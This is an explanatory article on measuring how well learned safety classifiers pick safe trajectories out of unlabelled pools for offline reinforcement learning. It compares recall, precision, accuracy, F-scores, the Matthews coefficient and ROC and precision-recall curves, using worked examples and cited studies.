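# Evaluating learned safety classifiers: recall, precision, accuracy and correlation with true safety

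## What is a learned safety classifier asked to find?

A learned safety classifier is a statistical model that scores how safe a recorded behaviour was. The record might come from a robot crossing a room, a car on a public road, or a software agent that books hotels and sends email. Developers mostly use these classifiers to pick out the safe recordings from a large unchecked collection, so that they can train a new system on those alone. It is hard to say how well a classifier does this, because the four common measures (recall, precision, accuracy and correlation with true safety) can give sharply different results for the same classifier. All four depend on what "safe" means here, which is narrower than the everyday meaning.

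### Cost, budget and the constrained problem

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system uses rewards to learn which actions to take. At each time step, the system is in some state, and a rule called its *policy*, usually a neural network, picks an action. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions in one episode, from start to finish. Each step earns a *reward*, and the sum of the rewards in a trajectory is its *return*, the usual measure of task success.

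Safety is measured by a *cost*, separate from the reward. A step's cost is zero when nothing goes wrong and positive when, for example, the robot enters a hazard zone or breaks a speed limit. The *budget* is the highest total cost a trajectory may have. Penalties could be folded into the reward instead, but keeping the two separate is useful because the cost can be much harder to specify than the reward. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car, where the reward is easy to write down (time taken to reach the destination) and only the cost is hard to specify.

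The standard formal statement is the constrained Markov decision process. Write $r$ for the reward, $c$ for the cost and $b$ for the budget. The problem is to find the policy $\pi$ that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le b,$$

that is, to earn as much as possible while the expected cost stays within the budget. The factor $\gamma$, a little below 1, makes later steps count for less. There can be several costs, each with its own budget.

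The constraint applies to the average cost over many episodes, but a classifier judges each episode's trajectory separately. If the budget is 20 and a policy has zero cost in nine episodes and a cost of 150 in the tenth, its average cost is 15. The policy satisfies the constraint even though one trajectory in ten is far over the limit. *Certified Safety Curation* (Haroon and Fleming, 2026) calls a policy safe when its expected cost is within budget, and a trajectory unsafe when its own total cost exceeds the budget. The classifier has to find unsafe trajectories. A trajectory's *ground-truth safety label* is its true status, safe or unsafe.

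If a dataset records the cost of every step, trajectories can be labelled safe or unsafe without a classifier. In *Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trajectory Classification*, Gong, Kumar and Varakantham (2025) add up the costs of each trajectory, split the dataset at a threshold (40 in their illustration), and then rank the safe trajectories by return. When the costs are not available, a learned safety classifier is used to predict the label instead.

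### Why the costs are missing, and what replaces them

Often no cost function exists because nobody knows how to write one down. Low, Gong and Kumar (2025), in *TraCeS*, give the example of a car leaving its lane to avoid a pothole or an animal. Time spent outside the lane is easy to measure. But the same detour is fine at low speed around an obstacle and unacceptable at high speed on a clear road, so no combination of a fixed penalty per second and a fixed limit gets both cases right. Chirra and colleagues add risky overtaking and aggressive lane changes, which depend on every other vehicle and pedestrian in the scene and partly on the preferences of the person judging. Even a cost that somebody could define may be too expensive to apply. According to *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* (2026), having experts annotate old recordings step by step is impractical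 at scale.

People can supply something coarser, sometimes a handful of trajectories that they know to be unsafe. *SafeDICE* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2023) observes that such examples tend to accumulate without deliberate collection, as with black-box recordings of crashed cars or toxic replies reported by chatbot users. The rest of the data is a large unlabelled pool that mixes safe and unsafe behaviour. *OSIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2026) uses the same kinds of data but disputes the earlier method's assumption that the pool holds only low-cost and high-cost trajectories. It argues that trajectories in real datasets span the whole range of costs. This matters for evaluation too, since a classifier is most likely to misjudge trajectories near the cost budget.

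In the reverse case, a handful of trajectories are known to be safe. *DexDICE* (Seo, Shyn and colleagues, 2026) again assumes an unlabelled pool, along with demonstrations from two experts. One is cautious and keeps to the rules but may do the task poorly, and the other is skilled but may break the rules. It trains a model to tell the cautious demonstrations from the pool. Learning from one known class and a mixture affects how the result can be measured.

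Comparisons are easier for the judge. Haroon and Fleming show pairs of short clips and record only which of the two is safer. This ordering cannot show where the budget lies, because the safer clip may still come from a very unsafe run, so they also collect yes-or-no answers on whether each of 200 whole episodes is over budget. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) similarly combines comparisons with safe-or-unsafe labels.

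Finally, some methods use only labels on whole trajectories. Low and colleagues learn from accept-or-reject verdicts. In *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL*, the label records whether a safety monitor halted the episode. Such labels show whether something went wrong, but not when. Checkpoints narrow down the time. If a run is acceptable up to step 20 but unacceptable up to step 40, the violation happened in steps 21 to 40.

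### From a score to a selection

All of this supervision must lead to a decision to keep or discard each trajectory in the pool. For example, *SafeMIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2025) starts with 50 known unsafe trajectories and a pool of 200 unlabeled ones, and trains a network $\hat c$ to give every state-action pair a number between 0 and 1, with higher numbers for riskier pairs.

They have no labels for individual steps and cannot assume the pool is safe, so they train $\hat c$ by comparing groups of clips. They draw a "bag" of 128 short clips from the unsafe set and another 128 from the pool. For each clip, they sum $\hat c$ over the steps, discounted by $\gamma$, and then average these sums over the bag. They adjust the network so that the unsafe bag has the higher average. The clips are 5 steps long on tasks with a speed limit and 10 on navigation tasks.

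This can work even though the pool also contains unsafe trajectories, because larger bags are more likely to include a safe one. If a fraction $\alpha$ of the pool is safe, a bag of $K$ trajectories contains at least one safe trajectory with probability $1-(1-\alpha)^K$. When a tenth of the pool is safe, that probability is 10% for a bag of one, 57% for a bag of 8, and almost 100% for a bag of 128. One safe trajectory is enough to pull the bag's average cost below that of an all-unsafe bag, assuming that unsafe trajectories all have about the same cost, which may not be true. Clips add another problem, because five steps cut from a dangerous run may be harmless. Burnwal and colleagues rely on the size of the bag to average such cases out.

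The trained network then scores the pool. For each trajectory one adds up the estimated costs and keeps it if the sum is no more than a threshold $\hat b$:

$$\text{keep } \tau \quad\text{if}\quad \sum_t \gamma^t\,\hat c(s_t,a_t)\le \hat b .$$

The trajectories that pass are called the *selection*. In the last stage, *behaviour cloning*, a new policy learns to copy the actions in these trajectories.

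The true budget counts violations, while $\hat b$ is a cutoff on $\hat c$, whose scale depends on training, so a limit of 25 collisions does not translate into any particular $\hat b$. A network could rank the pool perfectly by safety and still yield a bad selection if $\hat b$ is set in the wrong place. The discount factor of 0.99 used here adds a distortion, because a violation 300 steps into a run counts for about a twentieth of the same violation at the start.

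In their experiments, Burnwal and colleagues clone the entire pool instead of applying the hard threshold, and give each trajectory the weight $\exp(-\text{estimated cost}/\beta)$, with $\beta=0.5$. This works somewhat like a threshold because the weight falls quickly as estimated cost rises: an increase of 1 shrinks it about sevenfold, and an increase of 5 shrinks it about 22,000-fold. Counting how many safe trajectories the method finds still requires the hard threshold, because a weight neither accepts nor rejects a trajectory. OSIL is even further from a threshold, since it uses its learned cost as a penalty during cloning and never selects trajectories.

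The test was also fairly easy because it left out runs with mid-range costs, which are the hardest to classify with a threshold. Both sets came from high-return runs in a public collection of simulator recordings, with the safe runs taken from the lowest quarter by cost and the unsafe runs from the highest. On the task with a two-legged walker, the safe runs had an average cost of 12 and the unsafe runs 325.

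Adding up the scores of individual steps is only one way to score a trajectory. A sum matches the definition of cost, but when every step gets a positive number, a long careful run can total more than a short reckless one. Haroon and Fleming instead average a score that rises with safety. Their comparisons of clips determine sums over many states far better than the value of any single state, and averaging over hundreds of states cancels the noise. However, one bad collision may hardly change the average over a thousand quiet steps. *DreamGuard* (2026), which concerns guardrails that monitor software agents as they run, uses the strictest rule, under which a single flagged step makes the whole trajectory unsafe. This rule suits a budget of zero, but it lets small errors accumulate. A step-level detector that wrongly flags 1% of harmless steps, independently, would flag 63% of harmless trajectories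 100 steps long.

### Steps, segments and whole trajectories

A figure for precision or recall means little unless the reader knows what the classifier was judging. *EMBGuard* (2026), which studies guardrails for robots that plan household-style tasks from what they see, treats every step as a separate case. Each of its test trajectories contains exactly one risky step, so most of the steps are safe but no trajectory is safe as a whole.

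Segments fall between single states and whole trajectories. Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2025), in *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, label short segments of behaviour as safe or unsafe. Chirra and colleagues do the same, and count a segment as unsafe if it contains one unsafe state. They chose this rule because human judges apply it more consistently than a looser one. Their method then gives every state the label of its segment, so some harmless states are labelled unsafe. Shorter segments reduce this problem, though only single-step segments are certain to remove it, and they also give the judge more work.

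A model can be good at recognizing risky logs but much worse at finding and classifying the risky steps in them. *HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on logs of software agents, which averaged 24 steps. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 80.34 out of 100 at telling risky logs from safe ones, on a measure that combines precision and recall. When it had to find the risky steps and name the type of failure, it scored 45.88 with five broad types and 36.07 with finer ones. Some of that drop comes from having to name the right type, so the drop would be smaller for finding the steps alone.

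For choosing training data, the whole trajectory is probably the right unit to judge. Haroon and Fleming gave a step-by-step reweighting method the exact cost of every step, which is more than any learned classifier could provide, and it still produced policies with costs as high as 235 against a budget of 20. They argue that avoiding a hazard takes many coordinated steps, which reweighting breaks up. Filtering by segments also did badly, even with full labels. However, Burnwal and colleagues compared weighting steps with weighting trajectories on two tasks and found little difference. Below, a classifier judges whole trajectories unless otherwise stated.

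### Four outcomes, and which class is "positive"

Once a threshold is set, each trajectory has one of four outcomes, because it is either safe or unsafe and the classifier either accepts or rejects it. The names of these outcomes depend on which class, safe or unsafe, we call "positive".

| What happens | If "safe" is positive | If "unsafe" is positive | Effect on the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
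| Safe trajectory accepted | true positive | true negative | good data kept |
| Safe trajectory rejected | false negative | false positive | good data lost |
| Unsafe trajectory accepted | false positive | false negative | bad data let in |
| Unsafe trajectory rejected | true negative | true positive | bad data kept out |

The classifier's task is to pick safe trajectories out of a pool, so "safe" is the positive class, and the dangerous error is a false positive, an unsafe trajectory that the classifier selects as safe. Recall is the share of truly safe trajectories that the classifier selects, and precision is the share of selected trajectories that are truly safe.

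Most work on guardrails and monitors instead treats unsafe as the positive class, since a monitor exists to detect danger. *DreamGuard* and *HINTBench* do this, as does *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026). A false positive in that paper is a false alarm, which is a nuisance, whereas a false positive in the table's second column is a hazard. The 0s and 1s in a dataset don't reliably show which class is positive. Haroon and Fleming write 1 for unsafe although they aim to select safe trajectories, while Low and colleagues write 1 for a run that has not yet violated its constraint. Checking which error a paper calls a false alarm is a quicker way to tell.

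The choice of positive class can reverse a judgement of a classifier. In *ATBench*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) had models read 1,000 logs of software agents, 497 unsafe and 503 safe, with unsafe as the positive class. They report a precision of 68.5% and a recall of 87.1% for GPT-5.4, which looks like a detector that misses few unsafe logs but raises many false alarms. Those percentages imply that the model flagged about 433 of the unsafe logs and 199 of the safe ones. It therefore passed 368 logs as safe, of which 304 were safe. With safe as the positive class, the same verdicts have a precision of 82.6% and a recall of 60.4%. Someone using the model to select safe logs for training data would get a set in which about one log in six is unsafe, and would discard about two-fifths of the safe logs.

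## What do recall and precision say about a selection?

Recall and precision have the same numerator, the number of safe trajectories that the classifier accepts, but different denominators. Write TP, FP and FN for the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives, with safe as the positive class. Then

$$\text{recall}=\frac{TP}{TP+FN},\qquad \text{precision}=\frac{TP}{TP+FP}.$$

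Recall is the fraction of safe trajectories in the pool that the classifier selects, and precision is the fraction of selected trajectories that are safe. Low recall means the classifier missed many safe trajectories, while low precision means many of those it selected are unsafe. Some papers instead report the unsafe fraction of the selection, which is one minus precision.

Suppose three classifiers select from the same pool of 1,000 trajectories, of which 100 are safe. A selects 100 trajectories, 70 of them safe. B selects none. C selects 200, 90 of them safe.

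| | Safe accepted (TP) | Unsafe accepted (FP) | Safe rejected (FN) | Unsafe rejected (TN) | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 30 | 30 | 870 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 100 | 900 | 0 | undefined |
| C | 90 | 110 | 10 | 790 | 0.90 | 0.45 |

B's precision is zero divided by zero. Evaluation software usually prints 0 in this case, but some packages let the user choose 1, which would make B's selection look perfectly clean.

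Neither recall nor precision uses the number of unsafe trajectories rejected. If the pool had 9,000 more unsafe trajectories and A rejected them all, A's recall and precision would both still be 0.70. Accuracy does include rejected unsafe trajectories, and on the original pool it is 94% for A, 90% for B and 88% for C.

Some papers, however, use the word "accuracy" for precision. Precision is a fraction of the selected trajectories and accuracy is a fraction of the whole pool, so the denominator shows which one a paper is reporting. C has a precision of 45% and an accuracy of 88%, so confusing the two can be a serious mistake. Methods that learn from comparisons use another denominator. Haroon and Fleming report a held-out accuracy between 0.798 and 1.000, which is the share of *pairs of clips* that their network puts in the right order. They drew the pairs from the safest and least safe quarters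 of the data, which makes them easier to order than average pairs, and the figure involves no threshold or selection.

### What the two errors cost

Unsafe trajectories in the selection do harm because behaviour cloning copies every action in it, good or bad. When Burnwal and colleagues cloned their whole mixed pool as a baseline, the resulting policy had higher costs than a reference policy trained with the true costs, on both the speed-limit and navigation tasks. Haroon and Fleming compared 235 selections with the policies trained on them. After allowing for differences between tasks, they found that the unsafe fraction of the selection explained 41% of the variation in the policy's cost. Precision therefore matters a good deal, but other factors account for more than half of the variation.

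Rejecting a safe trajectory wastes data. This does little harm when safe trajectories are plentiful, but it can make the policy *less safe* when they are scarce. In two of Haroon and Fleming's tasks, both with a budget of 20, a smaller and stricter selection from the same scores had opposite effects. For Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot with few safe runs in its pool, the policy's average cost fell from 33 to 3. For Swimmer, whose pool was already fairly clean, it rose from 15 to 59, which they attribute to the lost data. The Swimmer result is weak evidence on its own because it varied widely over five training runs. But selection also raised the cost for a different learning method on a two-legged walker, from 17 with the full pool to 51 with a selection a fifth of the size, even though only 14% of that selection was unsafe.

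*Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026) reports a similar result for software agents, although its filters select coding tasks for quality rather than safety. The strictest filter removed 4,124 of 5,000 tasks and left 582 successful trajectories for training. Most of the others left between 1,330 and 1,424. The filter that produced the best model was in between, with 1,087. The filters also keep different tasks, so the amount of data may not fully explain the result.

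Wrongly rejecting a safe trajectory matters more when there are few safe ones. A discards 30 of 100 safe trajectories, which may leave too few to learn from, whereas discarding 3,000 of 10,000 would probably leave enough.

### Moving the threshold

The recall and precision of a classifier that produces a score depend on its threshold. Suppose A and C are the same scorer with a strict and a loose threshold. Moving from the strict threshold to the loose one increases the selection from 100 trajectories to 200, adding 20 safe trajectories and 80 unsafe ones. The added trajectories are only 20% safe, but that is still twice the pool's share. If the threshold is so loose that everything passes, recall is 1 and precision is 0.10, the safe share of the pool. If it is so strict that nothing passes, the selection is the same as B's.

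Loosening the threshold never lowers recall, because every trajectory already accepted stays in the selection. It usually lowers precision, but precision rises when the newly added trajectories include a higher proportion of safe ones than the existing selection. This can happen near the top of the ranking, because the most extreme scores can be unreliable, as Haroon and Fleming found. Partly for that reason, the strictest threshold they try keeps the top 15% when they search for a selection they can certify as mostly safe.

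The trade is sometimes cheap. One of their navigation tasks has a robot drive to a series of goals among hazards. The top 15% of the pool by score was 12.2% unsafe, the top 30% was 18.3% unsafe, and the top 35% was 20.8% unsafe. Between the first threshold and the last, precision therefore fell from 0.88 to 0.79. The number of safe trajectories accepted went from about 13% of the pool to about 28%, so recall more than doubled. (We can work out this ratio without knowing how many safe trajectories the pool contains, because that number cancels.)

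The size of the selection also limits both measures. If the pool has 100 safe trajectories, a selection of 200 cannot have a precision above 0.50, and a selection of 50 cannot have a recall above 0.50. C's precision of 0.45 is close to the maximum for its size, so its main fault is that it selects too much. In Hopper, about 11% of the pool is safe, so any selection of a quarter of the pool has a precision of at most 0.44. When Haroon and Fleming selected a quarter, the cloned policy had an average cost of 60, compared with 20 when they selected only as many trajectories as were truly safe.

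At that last size, precision and recall are always equal, because the selection is as large as the number of safe trajectories and the two measures therefore have the same denominator. This is why A has 0.70 for both. Haroon and Fleming use this size to compare their score with simpler selection methods, such as picking at random, which would give 0.10 on both measures in our pool. The comparison is fair in that no method can gain by selecting more or fewer trajectories than the others. But it yields only one number per method, so it cannot distinguish a method with good recall from one with good precision. For example, two scorers might both find 70 safe trajectories in their top 100, but the first scorer's top 50 might all be safe, while only 35 of the second's are. Somebody who wants a small, clean training set should prefer the first scorer, but the comparison at 100 does not show this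 difference.

A further difficulty arises when we compare precision between pools. Recall depends only on the safe trajectories, and the false positive rate only on the unsafe ones, but precision depends on the mixture. If a fraction $\alpha$ of the pool is safe, then

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\alpha\cdot\text{recall}}{\alpha\cdot\text{recall}+(1-\alpha)\cdot\text{false positive rate}}.$$

A accepts 30 of 900 unsafe trajectories, a false positive rate of 3.3%. If half the pool were safe, the same recall and false positive rate would give A a precision of 0.95 instead of 0.70.

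### F1 and its weighted form

The F1 score combines the two measures into one. It is their harmonic mean, which lies closer to the lower of the two than an ordinary average does:

$$F_1=\frac{2\cdot\text{precision}\cdot\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}.$$

A scores 0.70 and C scores 0.60. The second version of the formula gives B a score of 0, even though B's precision is undefined.

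F1 treats an unsafe trajectory accepted and a safe one rejected as equally bad, which for training data they seldom are. The weighted form has a parameter $\beta$ to set the exchange rate:

$$F_\beta=\frac{(1+\beta^2)\,TP}{(1+\beta^2)\,TP+\beta^2\,FN+FP}.$$

Here $\beta^2$ is the number of unsafe trajectories accepted that count as much as one safe trajectory rejected. With $\beta=2$, C scores 0.75 and beats A, which scores 0.70 for any $\beta$ because its precision and recall are equal. With $\beta=0.5$, C drops to 0.50. A and C score the same at $\beta^2=2.5$, so C is the better classifier only if rejecting a safe trajectory is more than 2.5 times as bad as accepting an unsafe one. When the goal is safety, accepting an unsafe trajectory is usually worse, so a $\beta$ below 1 makes more sense, though someone with very little safe data might reasonably choose a higher value.

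The choice of positive class also affects F1. With unsafe as the positive class, the F1 scores are 0.97 for A, 0.95 for B and 0.93 for C, so B, which selects nothing, now scores higher than C. An F1 score is hard to interpret without knowing which class was treated as positive.

### Raising the penalty for unsafe acceptances

Developers can also weight one type of error more heavily than the other during training. *Learning-based Adaptive Safety-Critical Control With Evolving Unsafe Regions* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does this for a simulated robot arm that has to keep its tip away from an irregular stack of parts and cargo. The classifier, which classifies points in the plane instead of trajectories, is trained on 5,792 labelled points. About 1,565 of these are unsafe, based on the percentages in the paper.

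For any point, the trained network in effect adds up the evidence $T$ from safe training points and the evidence $S$ from unsafe ones. It classifies the point as safe if

$$(1+c_2)\,T\ \ge\ (1+c_1)\,S,$$

where $c_1$ is the penalty for calling an unsafe point safe and $c_2$ is the penalty for the opposite error, which they fix at 1. Raising $c_1$ from 1 to 6.92 makes the unsafe evidence count almost four times as much, relative to the safe evidence, as it did before. $T$ and $S$ themselves don't change. So the penalty acts very much like a threshold: wherever $S$ is positive, it raises the ratio of safe to unsafe evidence that a point needs in order to pass.

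| Penalty $c_1$ | Unsafe points accepted | Safe points rejected | Recall of the unsafe class | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77 | 82 | 95.08% | 97.25% |
| 2 | 19 | 157 | 98.79% | 96.96% |
| 5 | 1 | 314 | 99.94% | 94.56% |
| 6.92 | 0 | 387 | 100% | 93.32% |
| 10 | 0 | 482 | 100% | 91.68% |

(This is accuracy in the proper sense. At a penalty of 1 there are 159 errors among 5,792 points, or 2.75%.)

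As the penalty rises, preventing each unsafe acceptance means rejecting many more safe points. Raising the penalty from 1 to 2 prevents 58 unsafe acceptances and rejects 75 more safe points, a little over one for each. Raising it from 2 to 5 prevents 18 more, at almost nine safe points each. Preventing the last one means rejecting another 73. No unsafe acceptances remain at 6.92, so raising the penalty to 10 only rejects another 95 safe points. With safe as the positive class, the move from 1 to 6.92 raises precision from about 98% to 100% and lowers recall from about 98% to 91%.

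The classifier's perfect recall doesn't show that it would catch every new unsafe point. Hu and colleagues calculated the penalty, 6.92, as the smallest that puts every unsafe training point on the correct side, and then measured recall on those same points, so it had to be 100%. The classifier could still misclassify new unsafe points. The extra caution did help in their simulation, where the arm reached its target without a collision, while a version without the penalties ran into the obstacles. The value 6.92 is specific to this set of points, and they had to recalculate the penalty each time the unsafe region grew, settling on 5.32, 3.66 and 4.45 in turn.

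### When some failures are worse than others

All of these measures treat every unsafe acceptance as equally bad. *Adaptive Cost-Sensitive Machine Learning for Autonomous Robot Navigation Failure Prediction* (Ferzana, 2026) instead weights errors by severity. Its classifier uses one second of sensor and motion data to predict whether a simulated wheeled robot will fail within the next five seconds. Straying more than 3 metres from the direct path has a weight of 1, coming within 0.8 metres of an obstacle has a weight of 5, and a collision has a weight of 25. Failure is the positive class, so recall here is the share of failures that the classifier catches.

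*High-severity recall* is recall for failures with a cost of 5 or more, ignoring the rest. *Cost detection rate* covers all failures but weights each by its cost:

$$\text{cost detection rate}=1-\frac{\text{total cost of missed failures}}{\text{total cost of all failures}}.$$

If a classifier catches nine path deviations and misses one collision, its ordinary recall is 0.90 but its cost detection rate is 9/34, or 0.26. *Cost-weighted F1* is F1 with each caught or missed failure counted $1+c$ times, where $c$ is the failure's cost, and each false alarm counted once.

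Ferzana compared ordinary training, which corrects only for the rarity of failures, with two versions that give severe failures more weight. The fixed version uses the costs above. The adaptive version raises them further when the robot is moving fast, is close to an obstacle or has unreliable sensors. These are the results for logistic regression, the simplest of the four models tested:

| Training | F1 | High-severity recall | Cost detection rate | Cost-weighted F1 | False-alarm rate |
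|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.852 | 0.851 | 0.860 | 0.905 | 0.143 |
| Fixed weights | 0.804 | 0.985 | 0.977 | 0.935 | 0.333 |
| Adaptive weights | 0.748 | 0.998 | 0.994 | 0.921 | 0.499 |

The first row has the highest ordinary F1, although that model misses about 15% of the near-collisions. The models further down miss fewer, mostly because they raise more alarms. When Ferzana set the thresholds of the two weighted versions so that both had a false-alarm rate of about 0.333, high-severity recall was 0.986 with adaptive weights and 0.984 with fixed ones. The adaptive version is therefore hardly any better at telling dangerous moments from harmless ones. Stronger models had less to gain from weighting. Recall for XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, went from 0.998 to 1.000 with fixed weights.

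No robot collided in the main simulation, so Ferzana ran 600 more episodes with weaker obstacle avoidance, and 108 of them ended in a collision. Recall for collisions was 0.850 with ordinary training, 0.966 with fixed weights and 0.984 with adaptive weights. The false-alarm rates were 0.235, 0.413 and 0.799 respectively. Ferzana considers the fixed version more practical for most robots, which seems right, since the adaptive version raises an alarm in about four out of five harmless moments.

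A classifier that always raised the alarm would have perfect high-severity recall and a perfect cost detection rate, because neither measure counts false alarms. Cost-weighted F1 counts them, but gives a near-collision six times the weight of a false alarm. False alarms also had less effect on the score because Ferzana left out most of the harmless samples, which raised the share of failures from about 8% of the original samples to 43% of the test set. On that test set, a classifier that always raised the alarm would have a cost-weighted F1 of about 0.86, not far below the 0.905 for ordinary training. If we put the harmless samples back and assume the same error rates, cost-weighted F1 falls to about 0.76 for ordinary training and about 0.66 for fixed weights, which reverses their order. Plain precision falls from 0.83 to about 0.34 for ordinary training, and from 0.69 to about 0.20 for fixed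 weights.

When the aim is to select training data, severity matters most for the unsafe trajectories that are selected. Suppose the budget is 25 and A's 70 safe trajectories have an average cost of 10. If its 30 unsafe ones cost 26 each, the selection's average cost is about 15. If they cost 250 each, the average is 82. Precision is 0.70 in both cases, so it helps to report the selection's average cost as well. Haroon and Fleming note that they label a trajectory with a cost of 26 as fully unsafe when the budget is 25, and give this as a reason why some selections with a high unsafe fraction still produced policies within the budget.

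## Why can accuracy be high when the classifier is useless?

Accuracy, the share of the whole pool that the classifier labels correctly, is a weighted average of two success rates. One is recall, which covers the safe trajectories. The other is the *true negative rate* (or specificity), the fraction of unsafe trajectories that the classifier rejects, which equals one minus the false positive rate. Each rate counts in proportion to the size of its class. If a fraction $\alpha$ of a pool of $N$ trajectories is safe, then

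$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{TP+TN}{N}=\alpha\cdot\text{recall}+(1-\alpha)\cdot\text{true negative rate}.$$

In the pool of 1,000 trajectories with 100 safe ones, recall has a weight of only 0.1.

| | Recall | True negative rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.967 | 0.07 + 0.87 = 0.94 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 + 0.90 = 0.90 |
| C | 0.90 | 0.878 | 0.09 + 0.79 = 0.88 |

Classifier B has higher accuracy than classifier C, even though C finds 90% of the safe trajectories and B finds none. B labels every trajectory unsafe without examining it, and this is correct 90% of the time because 90% of the pool is unsafe.

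### What rejecting everything scores

Rejecting everything, as B does, gives an accuracy of $1-\alpha$, and accepting everything gives $\alpha$. The larger of these two numbers is the accuracy that anyone can reach with no classifier at all. The gap between a real classifier and one that rejects everything has a simple form:

$$\text{accuracy}-(1-\alpha)=\frac{TP-FP}{N}.$$

A classifier has higher accuracy than rejecting everything only if it accepts more safe trajectories than unsafe ones, meaning its precision is above 0.5. Classifier A accepts 70 safe and 30 unsafe trajectories, so its accuracy is 4 points higher than rejecting everything. Classifier C accepts 90 safe and 110 unsafe trajectories, so its accuracy is 2 points lower. For the same reason, accuracy is a poor guide for setting the threshold. Someone who maximizes it will stop loosening the threshold once fewer than half of the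 newly accepted trajectories are safe. If the scorer is weak and safe trajectories are rare, accuracy may be highest when the classifier accepts nothing.

Safe trajectories are scarce in some of the pools researchers use. In the simulator datasets that Haroon and Fleming used, the safe share ran from 9% to 52%, so a classifier that rejects everything would be 91% accurate on one pool and 48% accurate on another. Accuracy figures from different pools are therefore hard to compare. If A and C kept their recall and true negative rate in every pool, C would be less accurate than B wherever less than 12% of the pool is safe, and more accurate than A wherever more than 31% is.

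Five of these pools came from a separate set of simulated tasks, which Haroon and Fleming held back to test whether their method transfers. Their safe shares were 9.0%, 9.7%, 11.4%, 28.0% and 46.2%. On the first three, C would lose to B. If we pick trajectories at random from these three pools, as many as are truly safe, the expected accuracy is 80% to 84%, although only about a tenth of the trajectories picked are safe. Haroon and Fleming cloned policies from such random selections on all five tasks. Four of the policies exceeded the budget of 10, with average costs between 32 and 79, and only the one from the pool that was 46% safe stayed within it.

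Even a perfect ranking can have lower accuracy than rejecting everything. About 11% of Hopper's pool is safe, so selecting the top quarter wrongly accepts at least 14% of the pool. Accuracy is therefore at most 86%, compared with 89% for rejecting everything.

### Balanced accuracy and the Matthews coefficient

The obvious repair is to give the two success rates equal weight. *Balanced accuracy* is their plain average:

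$$\text{balanced accuracy}=\frac{\text{recall}+\text{true negative rate}}{2}.$$

Balanced accuracy is the accuracy the classifier would have if half the pool were safe. A classifier that accepts everything, rejects everything or picks at random scores 0.5, whatever share of the pool is safe.

The *Matthews coefficient* uses all four outcome counts:

$$\text{MCC}=\frac{TP\cdot TN-FP\cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}.$$

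Correlation with true safety is the ordinary correlation coefficient between two columns of zeros and ones, the classifier's verdicts and the true labels. It ranges from −1 to 1, and random picking scores about 0. If the classifier accepts everything or rejects everything, the formula gives zero divided by zero, which people usually count as 0.

| | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Matthews coefficient |
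|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0 (by convention) |
| C | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.58 |

Both alternatives correctly rank B last, but they rank A and C differently because they weight unsafe acceptances differently. In balanced accuracy, the 100 safe trajectories together count as much as the 900 unsafe ones, so rejecting one safe trajectory lowers the score as much as accepting nine unsafe ones. C accepts 20 more safe trajectories than A and 80 more unsafe ones, and it would still score higher if it accepted almost 180 more unsafe ones. In general the ratio is $(1-\alpha)/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the safe fraction of the pool, so each unsafe acceptance counts for less as the unsafe fraction grows. If only 1% of the pool were safe, the ratio would be 99 to 1. This weighting is usually backwards for choosing training data, since accepting an unsafe trajectory tends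 to do more harm than rejecting a safe one.

The Matthews coefficient also depends on how reliable each verdict is. Its absolute value is the geometric mean of two quantities, so it is high only when both are high. The first is recall plus the true negative rate minus 1, which carries the same information as balanced accuracy. The second is precision plus the fraction of rejected trajectories that are truly unsafe, minus 1. For A, both quantities are 0.67. For C, the first is 0.78 but the second is only 0.44, because more than half of the trajectories C selects are unsafe.

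Like balanced accuracy, the Matthews coefficient has another practical advantage in that it stays the same if we swap the positive and negative classes, whereas F1 changes. But neither balanced accuracy nor the Matthews coefficient lets the user specify how bad each kind of error is. If the user knows this, the weighted F score with a suitable $\beta$ is a more direct choice.

### ROC curves and precision-recall curves

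All the measures so far depend on a threshold. Two kinds of plot show a scorer's performance at every threshold, and researchers disagree about which to use when one class is rare.

A *ROC curve* (receiver operating characteristic) plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold loosens. A perfect scorer reaches the top left corner, with full recall and no false positives, while random scores follow the diagonal. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen safe trajectory scores higher than a randomly chosen unsafe one, so random scores give 0.5. A *precision-recall curve* plots precision against recall. The area under it is roughly the precision averaged over all levels of recall, and random scores give the share of trajectories that are safe, which is 0.10 in our pool.

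*The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) argues that ROC plots are misleading when negatives greatly outnumber positives, as they often do in bioinformatics, because readers misinterpret specificity. C shows how this can happen. Its recall of 0.90 and false positive rate of 0.12 put it close to the ideal corner of a ROC plot, but it accepted 110 of the 900 unsafe trajectories, more than all the safe ones it found. A precision-recall plot would show a precision of 0.45 at the same threshold, which makes it clear that more than half of the trajectories C selected are unsafe. If the pool had ten times as many unsafe trajectories of the same kind, C's precision would fall to 0.08, but its point on the ROC plot would not move.

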